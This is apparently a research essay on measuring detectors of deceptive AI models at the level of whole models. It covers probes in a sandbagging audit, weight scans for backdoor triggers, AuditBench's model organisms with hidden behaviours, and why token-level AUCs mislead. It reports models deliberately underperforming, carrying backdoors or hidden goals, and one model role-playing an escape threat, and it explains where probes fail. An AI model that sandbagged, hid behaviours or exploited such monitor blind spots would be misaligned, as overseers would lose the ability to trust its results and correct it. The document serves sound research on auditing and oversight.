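The probes correctly pointed to Cedar, one of the two sandbagging models. Its scores were high on many tasks, at both a middle layer and the final one, with or without the comparison to control conversations. No other model had such consistently high scores. Later analysis showed that Cedar's scores were higher when it sandbagged than when it worked at full ability, even among questions with the same outcome (right or wrong). The exception was tic-tac-toe, where the probe tended to give higher deception scores to games Cedar played well.

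Two other models, Baobab, which was benign, and Oak, which sandbagged, overused double negatives and repeated the options of multiple-choice questions. These habits were harmless, but the probes gave many of the passages containing them high deception scores. The team could see the cause but had no clean way to correct for it. Aligning medians doesn't solve this, because simple control conversations contain few such passages. In the later analysis, the benign models' average scores were generally not raised, so the false signals were probably clearer in individual token scores than in transcript means.

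The probes did not detect Oak's sandbagging. To check for this kind of failure, the team instructed each model to underperform and looked at whether the probe's scores rose as the test results got worse. On Oak they did not, so the team disregarded that probe instead of taking its scores as evidence that Oak was not sandbagging.

### One of five, then two of five

For its final verdict on each model, the team estimated the probability that the model was sandbagging. A verdict counted as correct if this estimate was at least 90% for a sandbagging model or at most 50% for a benign one. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In the second phase, it had 80 more hours and could also train the models to see how much their results improved.

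| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The team was right about one model out of five in the first phase and two out of five in the second. Treating its figures as scores gives a model-level AUC of 0.33 in the first phase and 0.58 in the second. But a random ranking of five models would score 0.33 or lower 40% of the time, so even the first result isn't clear evidence that the team did worse than chance.

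These results don't measure the probes' accuracy, because in the first phase the team didn't trust the probes enough and relied mainly on transcripts and prompts. It concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment. Taylor and colleagues think the probes would have led to somewhat better predictions. The stated probabilities may also be exaggerated, since the rules rewarded confident verdicts.

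A good reference model didn't prevent false accusations either. Yew was in effect a copy of the reference model, yet the team was 95% sure that it was sandbagging. The team had expected the audited models to be more capable than the reference, so ordinary weakness looked suspicious.

Taylor and colleagues say their results can't provide detection rates or statistical guarantees. They had only ten models, five of them from an easier practice round, and a single team, which could not repeat the test once it knew the answers. The test was useful for finding ways an audit can go wrong, such as the narrow control set.

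### Clean models trained at a different learning rate

Having several reference models doesn't help much if they are all alike. Khilar ran into this problem without using a probe in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026). The paper's method looks for backdoors, which are phrases that make a model misbehave when they appear in a prompt. It reads the suspect model's weights and never runs the model.

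Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, called the base model, that changes its weights. For every token in the vocabulary, Khilar measures how much these changes affect the early layers' processing of that token. It then compares the result with the same measurement for clean models, which come from the same base but have no backdoor. It expresses the difference in standard deviations, and the highest value over all tokens and scanned parts of the model is the model's score.

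Khilar set the threshold at the highest score among clean models not used to compute the averages. Every backdoored model in the study scored above it. But those clean models had all been trained with the same settings. When Khilar trained two clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, they scored 1.05 and 1.06 times the threshold, so both were wrongly flagged as backdoored.

The solution was to rescale the weight changes in each part of a model to the typical size for clean models before comparing them. The number of clean models flagged fell from two of six to none, and the scan still flagged every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects. Probe scores may need a similar correction, because the alignment in the sandbagging test shifted a model's scores up or down but did not adjust for scores that vary more than the reference model's.

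No false alarms among six clean models is still consistent with a false positive rate of up to 39%. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the three base models, the threshold came from a single clean model. The results also cover only models with at most half a billion parameters.

An evaluator should choose reference models that differ in the ways audited models might, including training settings, size and writing style. Ten clean models from one training recipe can show how much scores vary within that recipe, but the audited model may come from a different one.

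### When a model counts as bad

Researchers usually have to create the bad models that serve as positives. They train these models, called model organisms, to have a known hidden behaviour, so that they can check a detector against the truth. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) contains 56 model organisms based on Llama-3.3-70B. They cover 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appears in four models, each trained differently.

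To test auditing tools, Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent investigate each model and make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if one of the guesses was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. The success rate also depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest.

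These figures are closer to a true positive rate than to a measure of overall accuracy. Every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a benign model. The agent has to make ten guesses whatever it finds, so it would make ten about a benign model too. To get a model-level ROC curve, an evaluator would have to add benign models and ask the agent for a score instead of a list of guesses.

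Training a model to have a behaviour also doesn't guarantee that it shows the behaviour clearly. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each of their 56 models in 50 scenarios, and all of them showed their behaviour more often than the original Llama model. A later check used smaller AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, covering 13 of the 14 behaviours. For this check, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, fixed two criteria in advance:

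- The model had to show its behaviour on more than 50% of the prompts meant to trigger it.
- Its rate had to exceed that of the original Qwen3-14B by more than 20 percentage points, even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

Seven of the 13 models passed. Those that failed included the models trained to flatter users, to agree with users' mistakes and to favour Russia.

The two checks don't contradict each other, because they used different base models, prompts and criteria. A model could fail the second check because it rarely shows the behaviour, because the prompts didn't bring it out, or because the original model behaves almost the same way. The last explanation is plausible for flattery, which is common in ordinary chatbots.

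Such labels can make a detector look worse than it is. If the six models that failed behave like benign ones, a perfect detector would flag only seven of the 13 models labeled positive, for a measured TPR of 54%. The labels can also make a detector look better than it is if it picks up traces of the training itself. It might flag all 13 models and get a TPR of 100%, even if six of them don't misbehave.

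The label "benign" can be wrong. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that it may be wrong for Maple. In one of 3,200 tic-tac-toe transcripts from the sandbagging test, Maple played a melodramatic character who threatened to break out of a "virtual dungeon" and hunt down its captor. In AuditBench, the base model may have had odd behaviours before anyone added a hidden one, so an auditor who reports a different behaviour may have found a real problem.

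A useful model-level label states the behaviour, the prompts and the rate, for example "invents citations in more than half of its answers to requests for AI safety sources". The evaluator should also check that the behaviour appears under the prompts used in the audit. If it doesn't, the probe scores only ordinary transcripts, and a low score reflects the choice of prompts and is little evidence about the probe.

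### Why models from one base are not independent

Models fine-tuned from the same base share most of what they learned before fine-tuning, including much of how they represent honesty or deception. When Khilar scanned model weights for backdoors, the uncorrected token scores for two unrelated clean models from the same base had a correlation of 0.78. Most of what the scan measured therefore came from the base model rather than from a backdoor.

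Models built from the same base reduce the effective sample size. If ten benign models come from two bases, five from each, and scores within a base have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for correlated tokens and prompts gives an effective sample size of 10/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 3.3 independent models. As a rough guide, no false alarms among the ten would then be consistent with a model-level FPR of up to 59%, compared with 26% if they were independent.

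Models with the same hidden behaviour can be related in the same way, so their results may not be independent. Khilar's study ran the scan on four groups of eight models to identify a word from each model's trigger phrase. The scan succeeded for six models in each group, or 24 of 32 in total. The same four phrases appeared in every group, and all eight failures involved the phrase "Pelican dossier:". Khilar therefore treats the four groups as one result with a 25% miss rate, rather than as 32 independent attempts.

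AuditBench has a similar structure. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each of the 56 models, which gives 896 runs per tool. With chat access alone, the agent identified the concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but the habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. More runs would make these two rates more precise, but wouldn't show how well the agent would do on a behaviour outside the 14 tested or on another base model.

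A more serious problem arises if the bad and benign models come from different bases. In the sandbagging test, both bad models came from Llama-3.3-70B and none of the three benign ones did, so a detector that had only learned to recognise Llama-3.3-70B would have separated the five models perfectly. The rules forbade the team to work out which base each model came from, but an automatic detector could still rely on that difference.

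Comparing each model with a closely related one avoids this confusion. After the test, Taylor and colleagues compared how much changing the prompt improved each model with how much it improved that model's original version. The sandbagging models generally improved more than the benign ones on this relative measure, but not without the comparison. An outside auditor seldom has such an original version, especially one that is known to be benign and is about as capable as the audited model.

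Kane and colleagues trained five models with different hidden behaviours and paired each with a control that saw the same kinds of user prompts but always learned well-behaved answers. They then fine-tuned a small share of each model's parameters on examples that openly showed the behaviour, expecting a model that already had it to learn it faster than its control. When they tuned 5% of the parameters, the model with the hidden behaviour learned faster in all five pairs, which would happen by chance only once in 32 tests.

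The same method also distinguished Qwen3-14B from the seven AuditBench models that had passed the check. But there was only one negative, so this comparison can't show how much benign models differ from one another. Kane and colleagues say they have not established the method's false positive or false negative rates. The paired experiment used only Qwen3-8B, so testing whether its result holds more widely would require new pairs from other base models.

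## Why equal per-token AUCs can lead to opposite verdicts

A harmless token can get a high score because of the word itself, because its whole transcript scores high, or because all of its model's transcripts do. A token AUC depends only on the total spread of the scores, regardless of which source it comes from. Averaging over more tokens reduces only the variation between tokens, and adding transcripts never removes a difference between models. Two probes with the same token AUC can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same transcript.

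### Splitting the variance of benign scores

Write the score of token k in benign transcript j of model i as

z_ijk = A_i + B_ij + C_ijk.

A_i is the model's offset from the average benign model, B_ij is the transcript's offset from its model's average, and C_ijk is the token's deviation from its transcript's average. If these are 0.1, −0.4 and 0.9, the token's score is their sum, 0.6. We assume the three parts are independent with mean 0, and write their variances as σ²(model), σ²(transcript) and σ²(token).

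Averaging over m transcripts of n tokens each gives the model's mean score:

A_i + (1/m) · Σ B_ij + (1/mn) · Σ C_ijk

The model's offset is the same in every term, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The mean contains m independent transcript offsets and mn independent token deviations, so

Var(model mean) = σ²(model) + σ²(transcript)/m + σ²(token)/(mn).

For variances of 0.01, 0.49 and 0.50 and transcripts of 500 tokens, this gives:

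| Transcripts | Model part | Transcript part | Token part | Standard deviation of the model's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.001 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.049 | 0.0001 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0049 | 0.00001 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.0000001 | 0.10 |

The model component accounts for 1% of the variance in a single token's score, but over 99% of the variance in a mean over 10,000 transcripts.

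A token AUC that compares tokens from different transcripts and models depends only on the sum of the three variances, which is 1 here, so any other split with the same sum gives the same AUC. In practice the AUC usually doesn't depend on the model variance at all, because each model needs its own probe and evaluators tend to test one model at a time. The model's offset then shifts every token's score equally, which leaves the AUC unchanged.

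### Two probes with a token AUC of 0.95

Suppose two probes both have a token AUC of 0.95, so that positive tokens score on average 2.33 standard deviations higher than negative ones. Each deceptive transcript has 500 tokens, and the 50 positive ones raise its mean score by 0.233 standard deviations. Probe A's noise is independent between tokens, while half of Probe B's noise variance comes from an offset that all tokens in a transcript share.

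Probe A's transcript means have a variance of 1/500, while Probe B's have a variance of 0.5 + 0.5/500, about 250 times as large.

| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Token AUC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Standard deviation of transcript means | 0.045 | 0.708 |
| Separation between transcripts | 5.20 | 0.33 |
| Transcript AUC | 0.9999 | 0.59 |
| Transcript TPR at 1% FPR | 99.8% | 2.3% |

At a 1% false positive rate, Probe A flags almost every deceptive transcript and Probe B misses almost all of them. Longer transcripts wouldn't help Probe B, because its shared offset doesn't shrink as n grows.

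### A token AUC of 0.56 can be enough

A probe that barely beats chance on tokens can be excellent on transcripts. Suppose a property such as an angry tone raises every token in a 500-token response by 0.2 standard deviations. The token AUC is Φ(0.2/√2), or 0.56. If the errors are independent, the separation between responses is

0.2 × √500 = 4.47,

which gives a response AUC of 0.999 and a TPR of 98% at 1% FPR. Someone choosing between this probe and Probe B by token AUC would pick the wrong one for judging whole responses.

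This result depends heavily on the token scores being independent. If the tokens of a response share 1% of the variance, the response AUC falls to 0.90. If they share half, the AUC falls to 0.58.

### From transcripts to models

Now suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of its transcripts, and that the baselines of different models have a standard deviation of 0.1. Misbehaviour raises the model's mean score by 0.01 × 0.233, or 0.0023. With unlimited transcripts, the transcript and token parts vanish and the model part remains, so

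model-level AUC = Φ(0.0023 / (0.1 × √2)) ≈ 0.51.

This is the same for Probes A and B because the parts in which they differ have averaged out. At this misbehaviour rate, the baselines can differ by at most 0.001 if the model-level AUC is to reach 0.95.

Model-level AUC rises slowly as misbehaviour becomes more frequent. In AgentDecept, Zhang and colleagues found deception rates ranging from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In our example, a rate of 24.8% would give a model-level AUC of 0.66. Even a model that was deceptive in every transcript would reach only 0.95.

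Counting flags instead of averaging scores doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an evaluator sets Probe A's threshold at a 1% false positive rate on an average benign model. The probe would then flag nearly half of the harmless transcripts from a benign model with a baseline 0.1 higher, and almost none from one with a baseline 0.1 lower. Misbehaviour in 1% of transcripts can add at most one percentage point to the flag rate. Reading the flagged transcripts avoids the problem, because a confirmed case doesn't depend on how other models score.

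### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to have split the variance of raw probe scores into token, transcript and model parts. The proportions in these examples are therefore assumptions, but related measurements suggest that shared variation can be large.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* reports correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between a language model's repeated ratings of the same item. Probe B's shared half isn't extreme by that standard, though ratings and probe scores may behave differently.

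Some direct evidence that context affects probe scores comes from von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They collected true answers that models gave as ordinary assistants and false answers that the same models gave while playing characters such as a flat-earther. They then placed both kinds of answer after the same character prompt and scored them again. The table shows three of the earlier probes they tested on Llama-3.3-70B:

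| Probe | AUC, original prompts | AUC, same character prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on pairs of honest and dishonest replies (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Trained on answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |

The DolusChat and "Did you lie?" probes started with nearly equal AUCs, but one held up while the other ended up ranking most pairs in the wrong order. The prompt may explain this, but so may the fact that a true answer is unlikely from a flat-earther and goes against the instruction to play one. Von Klinski and colleagues found that many probes respond to such cues.

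Shared variation can also raise an AUC if it correlates with the labels. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for monitors that predict whether an agent will fail a task.

More than 99.93% of the pairs used to compute the pooled AUC compared runs from different tasks or models. A predictor that used only each task's difficulty reached a pooled AUC of up to 0.945, but an AUC of 0.5 within each task. Monitors meant to predict failure early in a run had AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task. Stopping runs early would have been worthwhile only at an AUC of about 0.84 to 0.93.

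The same issue can arise after a few tokens. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) rebuilt a published method for predicting from the start of a model's reasoning whether its answer will be right. After four tokens, the AUC was 0.849 over all problems and 0.496 between attempts at the same problem. A dataset with only one attempt per problem, like the original study's, can't be used to compare attempts at the same problem.

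*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) comes closest to a variance split for probes. It studies probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers build such a probe from prompts that announce a test and prompts that look like ordinary use, then report one number per model, based on the AUC at the best layer. Noël built 36 probes for each of four Qwen2.5 models, varying only the wording around identical tasks.

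Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the reported number. Most of the rest came from how each model responded to each wording. The correlation between the number and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the wording.

Noël then calculated how reliably the number would rank the models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one wording and one set of test items, reliability was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. As in the formula for a model's mean score, averaging over one source of variation doesn't reduce the others. But the 0.8% can't be used as an estimate of σ²(model), because Noël split the variance of a summary number in which differences between models are the signal.

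### Estimating the three parts

An evaluator with benign transcripts from several models can estimate the split from three variances. Suppose each model has 500 transcripts of 500 tokens:

1. The variance of token scores within a transcript is 0.50. This is σ²(token).
2. The variance of transcript means within a model is 0.491. Subtracting 0.50/500 leaves 0.49 for σ²(transcript).
3. The variance of the models' means is 0.011. Subtracting 0.491/500 leaves 0.010 for σ²(model).

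If neighbouring tokens are correlated, step 2 counts some token noise as variation between transcripts, but the variance of transcript means is still correct for transcripts of that length.

The variation between models is the hardest part to estimate, because each model contributes only one observation. If the baselines of five benign models have a measured standard deviation of 0.1, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 0.06 to 0.29, assuming the baselines are normally distributed. With ten models and the same measured value, the interval is 0.07 to 0.18.

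*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimates the reliability of a combined safety score based on models' behaviour rather than on probes. Its five models were too few for a precise result. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, so the score could be useless or very good for ranking models.

### When a token AUC does inform a verdict

If we know how the variance splits and what share of tokens is positive, we can convert a token AUC into a transcript AUC. Let p be the share of positive tokens and ρ the share of the variance that a transcript's tokens have in common. The earlier formula for the mean of correlated tokens then becomes

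D = p · d / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) and transcript AUC = Φ(D/√2).

With 10% positive tokens, 500 tokens per transcript and ρ = 1%, improving the token AUC from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the transcript AUC from 0.93 to 0.98. With ρ = 50%, the same improvement raises the transcript AUC only from 0.59 to 0.63, so it would be better to work on reducing the shared offset.

A verdict on a model also requires a stable baseline. If a model misbehaves in a share r of its transcripts, its mean score shifts by r · p · d, and the means of benign models must differ by much less than that. In the sandbagging test, a baseline shift alone made the benign model Maple look suspicious.

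A token AUC is most directly useful for locating a passage, such as the sentence a reviewer should read in a flagged transcript. Probe B is better for this. Its shared offset cancels when we compare two tokens from the same transcript, so its AUC within a transcript is Φ(2.33), or 0.99, compared with 0.95 for Probe A. The pooled AUC of 0.95 does not reflect this advantage.

### Why recalibration can't repair a ranking

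If a probe gives bad verdicts on new data, an evaluator can fix them by setting a new threshold when the threshold is the only thing wrong. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors for attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, set thresholds for a 5% FPR on curated harmless prompts. On real user prompts, one detector's FPR was 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model. A higher threshold would bring the FPR back to 5%, but the detector would then catch fewer attacks.

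Correcting a threshold can also show that a probe was worse than it seemed. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found an error in the published code that set the threshold for an earlier deception probe. Correcting the error lowered the probe's TPR at 1% FPR from the reported value of at least 96% to 73.2%.

A threshold only selects a point on the ROC curve. For Probe B's mean score, the available points include these:

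| Transcript FPR | Transcript TPR |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 83% | 90% |

To catch 90% of deceptive transcripts, the evaluator would have to flag 83% of harmless ones.

Separate thresholds for different models or topics can change the ranking across groups, because they are equivalent to subtracting a different number from each group's scores. But setting a threshold for one model requires transcripts from that model that are known to be benign, and the evaluator may not have any in an audit.

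Changing the score can also improve the curve. Hollinsworth and colleagues add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" to the transcript and run the probe twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They use the difference between the two scores, which removes any offset that the context adds to both.

Subtracting a transcript's median token score has a similar effect. Taking the maximum instead of the mean raises Probe B's transcript AUC from 0.59 to about 0.95, because 50 positive tokens stand out from the other 450. Subtracting the median before taking the maximum raises it above 0.999. But for the angry-tone probe, the signal raises every token's score equally, so subtracting the median would remove the signal along with the offset.

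Recalibration might also not fix a failure on new models. Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hide a behaviour. For two probes and a classifier based on output probabilities, median balanced accuracy (the average of the TPR and 1 − FPR) fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on these models. Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, so the drop could come from shifted scores, which a new threshold might fix, or from poorer separation between lies and honest responses, which a new threshold can't fix. Reporting the transcript AUC for each model would help distinguish the two.

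### What a report should state

Readers can judge a verdict only if the report gives the figures that a token AUC leaves out. For an imaginary audit, these might be:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | Episodes, for the labels, the TPR and the FPR |
| Aggregation rule | Highest average over 16 tokens in a row |
| Lengths | Median of 4,800 tokens, with 90% of episodes between 1,200 and 11,000; separate thresholds for four length bands |
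| TPR at a low FPR | 60% of 100 deceptive episodes, at an FPR of 1% on 1,000 fresh benign ones |
| Variance by level | Token 0.50, episode 0.49, model 0.01 |
| Number of models | Ten benign models from six bases; four misbehaving models from two bases |

Both rates have to use the same unit, which they don't in AgentDecept. The variances should describe the scores before aggregation, and the report should also give the spread of the final episode scores, since the formula for the mean doesn't apply to a maximum.

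The report should also show how the verdict changes under other reasonable methods. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes random variation, which shrinks with more data from the same design, from the effects of fixed choices such as the temperature or scoring method. More data doesn't remove those effects, so evaluators have to average over several designs or report the results for each.

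Noël tested 12 implementations of the same published probing method, which differed in details that can seem trivial, such as whether to ignore whitespace tokens and which layers to include. These details accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the reported number, more than any other single source.
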